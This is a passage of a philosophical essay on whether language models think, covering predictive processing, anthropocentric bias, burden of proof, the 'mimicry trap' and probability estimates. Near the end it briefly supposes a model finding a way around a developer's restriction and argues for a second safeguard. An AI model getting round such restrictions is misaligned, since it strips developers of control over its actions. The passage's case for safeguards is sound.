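Some neuroscientists and philosophers hold that the brain itself works by constantly predicting its sensory input. Karl Friston, Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy have developed different versions of this theory, known as predictive processing. The theory holds that higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back only the difference between the prediction and the actual input. The brain then reduces this error by either revising its picture of the world or moving the body so that the prediction comes true.

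How far it revises depends on how reliable each source of information is. In a simple case,

new estimate = expectation + w × (evidence − expectation),

where w is the reliability of the evidence as a share of the combined reliability of both. Suppose you remember a light switch as being 100 cm from the floor, and in a dim room it looks to be at 110. If your memory is three times as reliable as your sight in this light, w is ¼ and you reach for 102.5 cm. If you can see well and your sight is nine times as reliable as your memory, w is 0.9 and you reach for 109.

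If the theory is right, humans also only predict, so "it only predicts" can't be a reason to deny that something thinks. But neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain works this way, and even if all of it did, brains would still work differently from language models. A brain predicts light, sound and the state of the body at many time scales at once, while a language model predicts tokens. According to the theory, brains also constantly use their prediction errors to correct their current estimate of what is happening. A language model's errors are measured during training, but when it writes an answer, there is no correct token to compare each new token with. A model that outputs only text also can't make a prediction come true through physical movement, such as reaching for a switch.

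More direct evidence comes from studies of language. People read unexpected words more slowly, and a language model's probabilities predict how much more slowly. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in the brain's responses to sentences. But they also point out that people seem to rely mainly on areas outside the brain's language areas when following an unfamiliar rule or overriding a habitual answer. A close match between a model and the language areas is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons as people do.

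### Anthropofabulation and two related biases

Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for a mistake scientists make when they compare other species with humans. They define a mental capacity by the human version and exaggerate how well humans perform. A critic of language models makes this mistake if he says that real reasoning ignores subject matter and concludes that a model doesn't reason because its performance varies with subject matter. Lampinen and colleagues find this idea of reasoning, as the manipulation of symbols without regard to meaning, behind several sceptical papers. The critic can keep the definition and avoid the mistake by accepting that, by that definition, people often don't reason either. But this would largely remove the contrast with people that made the charge of mimicry interesting.

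Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two further ways of judging models unfairly by human standards. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is treating every failure as a lack of competence.

Researchers had found that people beat language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. The wording of a test can also require an extra skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, and also checked which one the models assigned a higher probability. Checking the probabilities often gave better results, because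 a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

Failures can have internal causes too. Small networks that learn to add on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2, sometimes develop a correct general method while answers they memorised earlier still interfere with it. Their scores on new sums stay low until the memorised answers fade. From the scores alone, we would say the networks couldn't yet add.

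But it isn't always clear which demands are extra. One group found that models could complete letter patterns such as ABC → ABE, MNO → ? about as well as people. Another group scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models did much worse. The first group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can use a program. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the failure. But one could equally say that keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of seeing the pattern, in which case the failure would count against the models.

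The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from us, it hasn't really solved it. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. They would deny competence to a model that only looked up memorised sums, but not to one with a general method that no human uses. Claude's method for 36 + 59 is a useful test case. Researchers found that the part that deals with 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts, such as citations where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number, and the method doesn't rely on a table of whole sums. It is therefore unlike column addition but more general than memorising, and the fair criticism would be about how well it works on longer numbers.

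One might object that we have no standard except human beings, since they are the only certain examples of thinkers who use language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to begin with human abilities, but want to treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. They also warn that if we define an ability partly by its biological material, machines will lack it by definition and no experiment could be relevant. The warning is a good one, but it doesn't show that everyone who insists on biology is biased. Millière and Rathkopf themselves describe a bias as a judgment without adequate justification, and Searle, for one, gave arguments for his view. Those arguments may be wrong, but they need an answer.

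Using people as the standard can also make language models look better than they are. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, found that humanlike terms were increasingly common across hundreds of thousands of research articles. They question assumptions that come with these terms, such as that models must reason in natural language or that researchers should assess models with tests made for people.

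### What people have besides their errors

A deflationist can accept that people copy, associate, misunderstand themselves and perhaps predict, but reply that this list of failings leaves out what is good about human thinking. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs. She learns about dogs by meeting dogs. She wants things for years at a time, and if she is wrong about the ice on a pond, she may drown. On this view, the comparison with shoppers and stockings makes people look like models only by leaving out everything that makes their thinking matter to them. This is a strong reply, but these features may relate to thinking in different ways, so we should ask of each whether a person who lacked it would still think.

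Children learn language from far less of it than models do. By a common estimate, a child has heard or read something like 100 million words by early adolescence, while Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, around 100,000 times as many. Millière and Buckner point out that the input also differs in kind, since children learn from speech and models from text and code. Children also reliably arrive at the right grammar with little explicit correction, which many linguists take as evidence that they are born with some knowledge of what grammars are like. Some evidence suggests that models can generalise from restricted data. For instance, models trained only on sentences in which the verb comes right next to its subject still got subject-verb agreement right when many words came between them.

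Needing a great deal of data isn't by itself a reason to say that a model doesn't think, since someone who took ten years to learn long division can still do it. The amount of data needed is better evidence about what the model learned. If a learner needs thousands of examples where others need three, we may suspect it is picking up many narrow rules instead of the general one, and we can test this with unfamiliar problems. Comparing how many words a model and a child receive also leaves out everything the child sees and touches, and whatever evolution has built into her brain.

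**Contact with the world** may be necessary for thoughts to be about dogs or ponds at all. But once a person has such thoughts, she can go on having them in a dark and silent room. She needs much less contact while she is thinking, and a mathematician may need almost none.

**Lasting aims.** Gilestro grants that a base model has no goals of its own. He thinks a chat model has only the goal-like behaviour that its training and instructions give it, while a system with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing goals. Working something out does seem to require an aim, because without one nothing would count as progress. But the aim only has to last as long as the problem. H.M., whose memory was damaged, could hardly have pursued a new project for a year, but he could follow a conversation. A daydreamer can think with no particular aim. Aims that last for years seem to be part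 of having a life, and they explain why people think about some things and not others.

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". One version of this objection is that thinking requires feelings. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, whom he called Elliot, who felt very little after surgery for a brain tumour, even about his own misfortunes. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list the options in a difficult situation and their likely consequences. But he couldn't choose sensibly among them, and his career and marriage failed. Feelings may therefore be essential to deciding what to do, but not to working out what follows from what.

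Another version is that a thinker has to treat mistakes as mistakes, so that finding a contradiction gives it a reason to change something. This is a much more plausible requirement for thinking. We can also look for it in a model, as in the experiments with counterexamples, without first deciding whether the model feels anything.

However, the people in these cases each lacked only one feature, and most had lost it late. Elliot had cared about things for years before his illness, and H.M. kept much of what he had learned as a child. No known person has lacked all of these features from the start, so a deflationist can reasonably say that some of them are necessary for becoming a thinker, even if an adult can keep thinking without them. We could use language models as the missing test case only if we already had some other way of telling whether they think.

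## Who has to prove what

Because there is no agreed test for thinking, people who disagree about language models often argue about who bears the burden of proof. That phrase can mean three things. In a debate, it means that anyone who makes a claim has to defend it, whether the claim is that models think or that they don't. As a question about evidence, it concerns what it is reasonable to believe until we learn more. As a practical question, it concerns which mistake would do more harm.

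A criminal trial separates who must argue first, what to believe, and how to act on that belief. The prosecution argues first because it makes the accusation. A juror may conclude from the evidence that the defendant is probably guilty, but she should still acquit him if she has a reasonable doubt, because the law treats convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one.

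Arguments about language models often confuse different burdens of proof. "You haven't shown that it thinks" is a fair reply in a debate, but it doesn't follow that the model doesn't think. People also treat practical warnings that users may trust a chatbot too much as evidence about what goes on inside it. Inflationists make the same kind of mistake when they refute a bad argument that models don't think and conclude that they do. Gilestro is more careful than most. He separates a claim about debate, that some sceptics can't say what would change their minds, from a claim about evidence, that the reasonable default has shifted. He admits that the second claim is much more open to dispute.

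### Starting from what models do

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the classic argument against demanding too much proof from machines. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. He noted that we usually adopt the "polite convention" that everyone thinks instead of arguing about this endlessly.

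This shows that we can't fairly demand a certainty about machines that we never have about each other. But we have better grounds than politeness for applying the convention to people, because they have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did. It doesn't follow that the convention should cover machines too.

Grzankowski and colleagues propose that if something appears to have a mind, we should treat it as having one unless we find a defeater, meaning information that cancels the support the appearance gives. They quote Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen pal. You would never need to see your pen pal to conclude that they had a mind. If the pen pal turned out to be a machine, Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to change your conclusion for that reason alone.

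The philosopher John Pollock's work on defeaters helps show what the example leaves out. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If a reliable friend tells you that it is white, you have evidence that it isn't red. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, you have no evidence that it isn't red, but its appearance is no longer good evidence that it is. A language model's training is like the lamp. We know not only that this pen pal is a machine, but also that it learned to write from an enormous collection of other people's letters, which could explain its own letters whether or not it thinks.

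Grzankowski and colleagues also put the burden of proof on anyone who argues that a model's history makes thought impossible, because cognitive scientists can rarely say what a mental state requires. That seems right as a rule for debate. Someone who says that only a creature with a body can think has to defend that claim. But if the defence fails, we still have no new reason to believe that the model thinks.

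Cappelen and Dever go much further. They begin with what they regard as plain observation. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. If you correct it about who wrote a book, it accepts the correction. They then argue step by step:

- Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and whatever it knows, it also believes.
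- Answering a question is an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals.
- Anything that chooses actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They claim that each feature is strong evidence for the next, but not that these links hold by definition.

Cappelen and Dever argue that we can observe that a model understands without first having a theory of understanding, which many critics would say we need. They reply that biologists found frogs long before anyone had a theory of what makes something a frog. If aliens told us jokes in English, they add, we wouldn't need to dissect them to find out whether they spoke it. They also think that people recognise minds with well over 99 per cent accuracy, since hardly anyone takes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object.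 Even ELIZA, they argue, didn't fool people for long. A vice-president who chatted with it without knowing it was a program was calling the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences.

That record is less impressive than it sounds, because refrigerators and neighbours are easy cases. Until a few years ago, practically everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so people who detected only fluent conversation would have had the same record as people who detected minds. Cappelen and Dever concede in a footnote that if we recognise minds by something that usually accompanies them, we shouldn't expect to be reliable when one occurs without the other. They answer that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But this shows only that we don't judge by appearance. Most such creatures talk and behave like people, and writers usually tell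 us what the creatures are thinking.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that thought experiments like the Chinese Room can't undermine their evidence. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the mere possibility that he is innocent gives us no reason to doubt his guilt. That is true, but we would have a reason if we learned that Jones is an actor on a film set. A model's training on human writing similarly gives us reason to reconsider their evidence, and it is also why Schwitzgebel and Pober would trust the talking alien more than the talking robot.

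The inference from correct answers to knowledge also has a problem. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct sums, but few people would say it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator doesn't understand questions. But then their argument depends almost entirely on their opening observation that ChatGPT does understand them, which their opponents deny.

Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the word. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people widely describe ChatGPT as explaining, guessing or lying, but they treat this usage only as evidence of what our mental words mean. Botanists could discover that kelp isn't a plant, but a theory that excluded most of what we call plants would probably be a theory of something else. Usage can likewise help determine what counts as a belief, but researchers still have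 to find out whether anything in a language model fits that description.

### The mimicry trap

Gilestro argues that some sceptics have made their position impossible to refute. They start from the conviction that a certain kind of being can't have some mental ability. The being then does something that would count as evidence of that ability in anyone else, and they reclassify the performance as imitation. Each of these steps can be reasonable. Together they form what he calls the mimicry trap if nothing the being could possibly do would change the verdict. He offers seven tests for detecting it:

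| Test | Question about the sceptic's argument | Is one failure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | Could any evidence change the verdict? | Yes |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality one that nobody could observe? | Yes |
| Ontological precedence | Does the verdict follow merely from what the system is? | Yes |
| Consistency | Would the sceptic apply the same standard to people? | No |
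| Goalposts | Did the sceptic abandon a test after machines passed it? | No |
| Mechanism | Is the complaint about how the system did it, not what it did? | No |
| Contamination | Does having learned from others count against the system? | No |

A "no" in the last column means that Gilestro looks for a pattern, because a single complaint, such as one about contamination, may be sound. He also challenges sceptics to suppose that models keep improving as they have over the past five years, until they match or beat human experts on unfamiliar problems and researchers find ever more sophisticated representations inside them. He asks at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry.

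The test of ontological precedence seems too strict. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of its origin, and on some theories origin also helps determine what a thought is about. Gilestro can answer that he means intelligence in a functional sense, the ability to reach goals flexibly in many environments, including new ones, and that origin doesn't matter to whether something has this ability. But then he has shifted the burden of proof only onto people who deny that language models are intelligent in his sense, and not onto those who, like Floridi, use "intelligence" to mean something that requires a grasp of meaning.

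Some of Gilestro's precedents come from research on animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to credit animals with humanlike mental traits. Gilestro, who discloses that his own laboratory studies insect cognition, describes an experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator move a ball to a target to get sugar water. When the watchers were alone, they rolled the nearest ball, although the demonstrator had used one farther away. A bee that simply copied would have used the farther ball. The experiment is persuasive whichever side has the burden of proof, because copying and a more flexible kind of learning predict different choices.

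De Waal's case against anthropodenial doesn't transfer easily to machines. He argued that if two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. Chimpanzees and humans inherited similar brains from a common ancestor, which makes a shared explanation likely. A language model resembles us because it was trained on our writing, so the resemblance doesn't give us the same reason to expect similar causes.

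The other precedent is the poet Phillis Wheatley, whom slave traders brought to Boston from West Africa as a child. According to Gilestro, she read English fluently within sixteen months and wrote accomplished verse by her early teens. In 1772 Boston printers refused to publish her poems because they didn't believe that an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent men then signed a statement that she had written them, and it appeared in her book the following year. Gilestro describes an oral examination before all eighteen, but the literary scholar Joanna Brooks has questioned whether it took place. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. Sceptics also held Wheatley's education against her, as if she had merely absorbed what she read.

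Gilestro stresses that the analogy is purely structural. Nothing in a dispute about language models is comparable to the wrongs done to enslaved people, and he doesn't base his case against today's sceptics on the comparison. The evidence is also very different. Wheatley was a human being, so everyone had overwhelming reason to believe that she thought, and those who denied it relied only on prejudice. People who doubt that a language model thinks can point to a training process that rewards it for reproducing human writing. Wheatley's story shows that people can use a charge of mimicry to dismiss any evidence against their conclusion, but it doesn't give us reason to assume that a particular sceptic is doing so.

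### A dog at the gate

Psychologists who study animals have their own rule against generous interpretations. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. His terrier Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony first lift it by accident while looking out through the railings, and then gradually get quicker at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches, but Morgan had reason to prefer the simpler explanation that Tony had repeated a lucky accident until he was good at it.

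Morgan's canon, as psychologists call the rule, seems to favour the sceptic about language models, because we also know something about how they learned. However, Morgan had watched Tony learn this trick, whereas nobody has traced how Claude found its rule for Knuth's problem. Morgan later added that the canon allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. The canon also assumes that we can rank abilities from lower to higher. That is difficult for animals, and such a ranking may not suit a system that can write a sonnet more easily than it can count the letters in a word.

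Another reason for caution is that people readily see minds in things. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually as people. Cappelen and Dever would reply that nobody believes on reflection that the shapes are alive, and that their own argument defends our considered judgments. But reflection includes asking how a thing works, and people who ask this about language models still disagree about whether they think.

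In *Behaviourism's Revenge*, Shevlin (2025) distinguishes anthropomorphism, our habit of attributing minds to things, from "anthropomimesis", the design of machines that communicate like people. He argues that the change from GPT-3 to ChatGPT came mainly from a new interface and new incentives rather than fundamentally new capabilities. Developers got the model to answer instead of just continuing a text, to take turns, and to keep up a persona. If Shevlin is right, people became much more inclined to see a mind in a system that had changed mostly in how it communicated. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that we detect minds almost infallibly.

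Shevlin also reports a survey of 300 Americans in which about two-thirds attributed at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT. In a much larger international survey, more than a third of people had felt that an AI system truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, often because it gradually changed its tone or asked unprompted questions. These surveys concern consciousness and feeling, so they don't measure how well people recognise thinking. But if most experts are right that current models are unlikely to be conscious, many people have misread signs that developers can train models to produce.

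Shanahan sees no harm in saying that a chatbot knows something, as long as everyone treats this as shorthand. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob, and then a question-answering system called BOT, which country lies to the south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi", and we might say that both of them knew. We also say that a phone thinks we are in the car park, and nobody takes that literally. The shorthand is much easier to take literally with a chatbot, so Shanahan recommends that we regularly remind ourselves how the system actually works.

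This is advice about which words will mislead people, not an argument that models don't think. Shanahan explicitly allows that a system based on a language model could one day deserve to be described in terms of beliefs and reason. He was also writing about the systems of 2022. One of his conditions for having beliefs about the world is being able to update them using evidence from the world. BOT couldn't do that, but a current system that runs a program and corrects its answer when the output shows it was wrong meets at least part of the condition.

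### How much a history of imitation cancels

The best reason for asking more of people who say that models think is the training itself. A calculation with invented figures shows how much it takes away. Suppose we start out 20 per cent confident that a system thinks, and that a thinking system would talk fluently with probability 0.9. If systems that don't think almost never talk fluently, say with probability 0.01, then hearing fluent talk should raise our confidence to

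(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 96%.

Now suppose that the system learned from a vast amount of human writing, and that even an unthinking system with this training would talk fluently with probability 0.8. The result is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%.

Fluent talk is now almost useless as evidence of thinking. But if we then find something else that is five times as likely to come from a thinker as from a fluent non-thinker, our confidence that the model thinks rises to about 58 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for two other starting points.

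| Starting confidence | After fluent talk, if non-thinkers rarely manage it | After fluent talk, if training makes it common | After the further evidence as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 96% | 22% | 58% |
| 50% | 99% | 53% | 85% |

So the history of imitation cancels nearly all the support that fluency would otherwise give. In this example it doesn't push our confidence below the initial 20 per cent, because an alternative explanation for the talk isn't evidence that the system doesn't think. Evidence that imitation explains badly still counts. The success of Claude's rule for Knuth's problem may be such evidence, and so may the swap of "spider" for "ant" that changed a model's answer from 8 to 6. How much either should count is a matter of judgment, and nobody has measured a ratio of five.

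The further evidence has to be independent of the talk, so more talk does not qualify. Each fluent conversation in the example favours thinking by a factor of 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Treating a hundred conversations as independent would multiply the odds by about 130,000, but that would be a serious mistake because the same training explains all of them. Cappelen and Dever appeal to the "vast amount" of evidence from people around the world who use these systems and believe they understand. If all those people are responding to the same fluency, a million of their judgements add very little to the evidence from the first few.

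The table also shows why arguments about the default are hard to resolve. After seeing the same evidence, someone who started at 1 per cent still thinks it very unlikely that the system thinks, while someone who started at 50 per cent thinks it very likely. Each of them needs to justify their starting figure. A sceptic who has grounds for believing that training on text rarely produces thinkers can start low. But the figure of 0.8 already accounts for the fact that such training explains fluent talk, so that fact is not an additional reason to start low.

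### What would show that a model only mimics?

People who believe that models think should also answer a version of Gilestro's challenge. If they explain away every failure and strange mechanism, their view is as hard to refute as the one he criticises.

Cappelen and Dever have the most trouble with the burden of proof. They call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks mental abilities, and point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up but clearly have minds. They also hold that their conclusions don't depend on the details of how ChatGPT works inside. The comparison with children doesn't help much, because we have plenty of other evidence that children think. When we don't know whether something thinks, its failures can matter a great deal. Cappelen and Dever do accept that a conversation can break down badly enough to show that a machine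 doesn't think, as ELIZA's did. They would also listen to a sceptic who identified a feature that thinkers must have and showed that models lack it. That is reasonable, but it leaves the sceptic to do all the searching for such a feature.

Gilestro writes that finding only circuits for memorised material inside the networks would have vindicated a strong version of the mimicry view. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Inflationists could be more specific. Before the spider experiment, they could have said that they would stop claiming the model had used the idea of a spider to reach its answer if that answer stayed at 8 after the swap.

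The taxi network that learned from the shortest routes made nearly perfect trips but had a poor map and trouble with detours. Similar findings could defeat the claim that a language model thinks about a whole subject. Suppose researchers found that a model answered ordinary chemistry questions very well, failed whenever a problem took an unusual turn, and had no internal states that kept track of the substances involved. Those who say the model thinks should then give up that claim about chemistry, though they could still make it about arithmetic.

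### Which view is simpler?

Both sides also claim to have the simpler view. Deflationists say that training explains a model's output without assuming it has thoughts, but this helps them only if it explains the output equally well. Gilestro uses the appeal to simplicity against sceptics. He argues that calling a performance mimicry implies that it lacks some property the real thing has. If that property makes no difference to anything we could observe, sceptics have assumed it exists only to protect their conclusion.

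He puts this in terms of probability. Suppose real intelligence depends on a hidden essence, and every possible observation is equally likely with or without it. Then each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1, so our confidence never changes. Electrons and dark matter are hidden too, but some observations are more likely if they exist.

This objection is a good one against a hidden essence, but most denials that models think don't need one. Someone who says that a model doesn't think isn't positing anything new, since everybody already accepts that people think. Mimicry, as Schwitzgebel and Pober define it, is a claim about why two things look alike, so it doesn't imply that the mimic lacks anything. A sceptic can also make a testable claim that may be false but isn't extravagant, for example that thinkers can use an intermediate result to answer a new question and models can't.

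Simplicity also depends on what we count. Morgan accepted that crediting a dog with reason would often be simpler than tracing its behaviour to a long series of lucky accidents, and he didn't base his canon on simplicity. For the taxi networks, "it has a map" is much shorter than a long list of rules of thumb. That explanation was largely right about the network that learned from random routes and wrong about the one that learned from the shortest routes. Choosing the shorter explanation would have given the same answer for both networks, and the researchers found the difference by looking inside them.

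### The cost of being wrong

People who credit a model with too much may rely on it to notice its own mistakes, as they would a careful colleague, or believe its account of how it reached an answer. Shevlin describes more extreme cases, such as that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested in the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 after plotting to kill the Queen. Chail had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion that he took to be an angelic being, which is far stranger than believing that a chatbot can reason.

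Crediting a model with too little can also do harm. A mathematician who is sure that models only repeat what they have read may ignore a correct objection to her proof. A developer with the same belief won't expect a model to find a new way around a restriction. Suppose the developer thinks there is only a 22 per cent chance that the model will get around it, and that a breach would cost 20 times as much as a second safeguard that would prevent it. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 0.22 × 20, or 4.4 times what the safeguard costs. The developer should pay for it while still believing that the model will probably fail, just as a juror may acquit a man she thinks is guilty because convicting an innocent man would be a worse mistake.

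Shevlin's moral argument concerns consciousness. If we treat machines as conscious when they aren't, we take on duties we don't owe them. He thinks it is a worse mistake to refuse to treat them as conscious if some of them can suffer. Comparing these mistakes doesn't help us decide how to treat a system that thinks but feels nothing, so it can't settle who has the burden of proof in a dispute about thinking alone.

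More exact wording can make both kinds of mistake less likely. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest the term "F-belief", after Jerry Fodor, for an internal state that has content and plays the causal role of a belief, without the self-awareness or emotion that may accompany human beliefs. Outside philosophy, describing the ability itself would be more useful. A doctor can plan around a system if she knows that it keeps track of a patient's medicines during a conversation but often misses a contradiction in the notes, whereas if she hears only that it thinks, or that it doesn't, she still has to guess what it will do.
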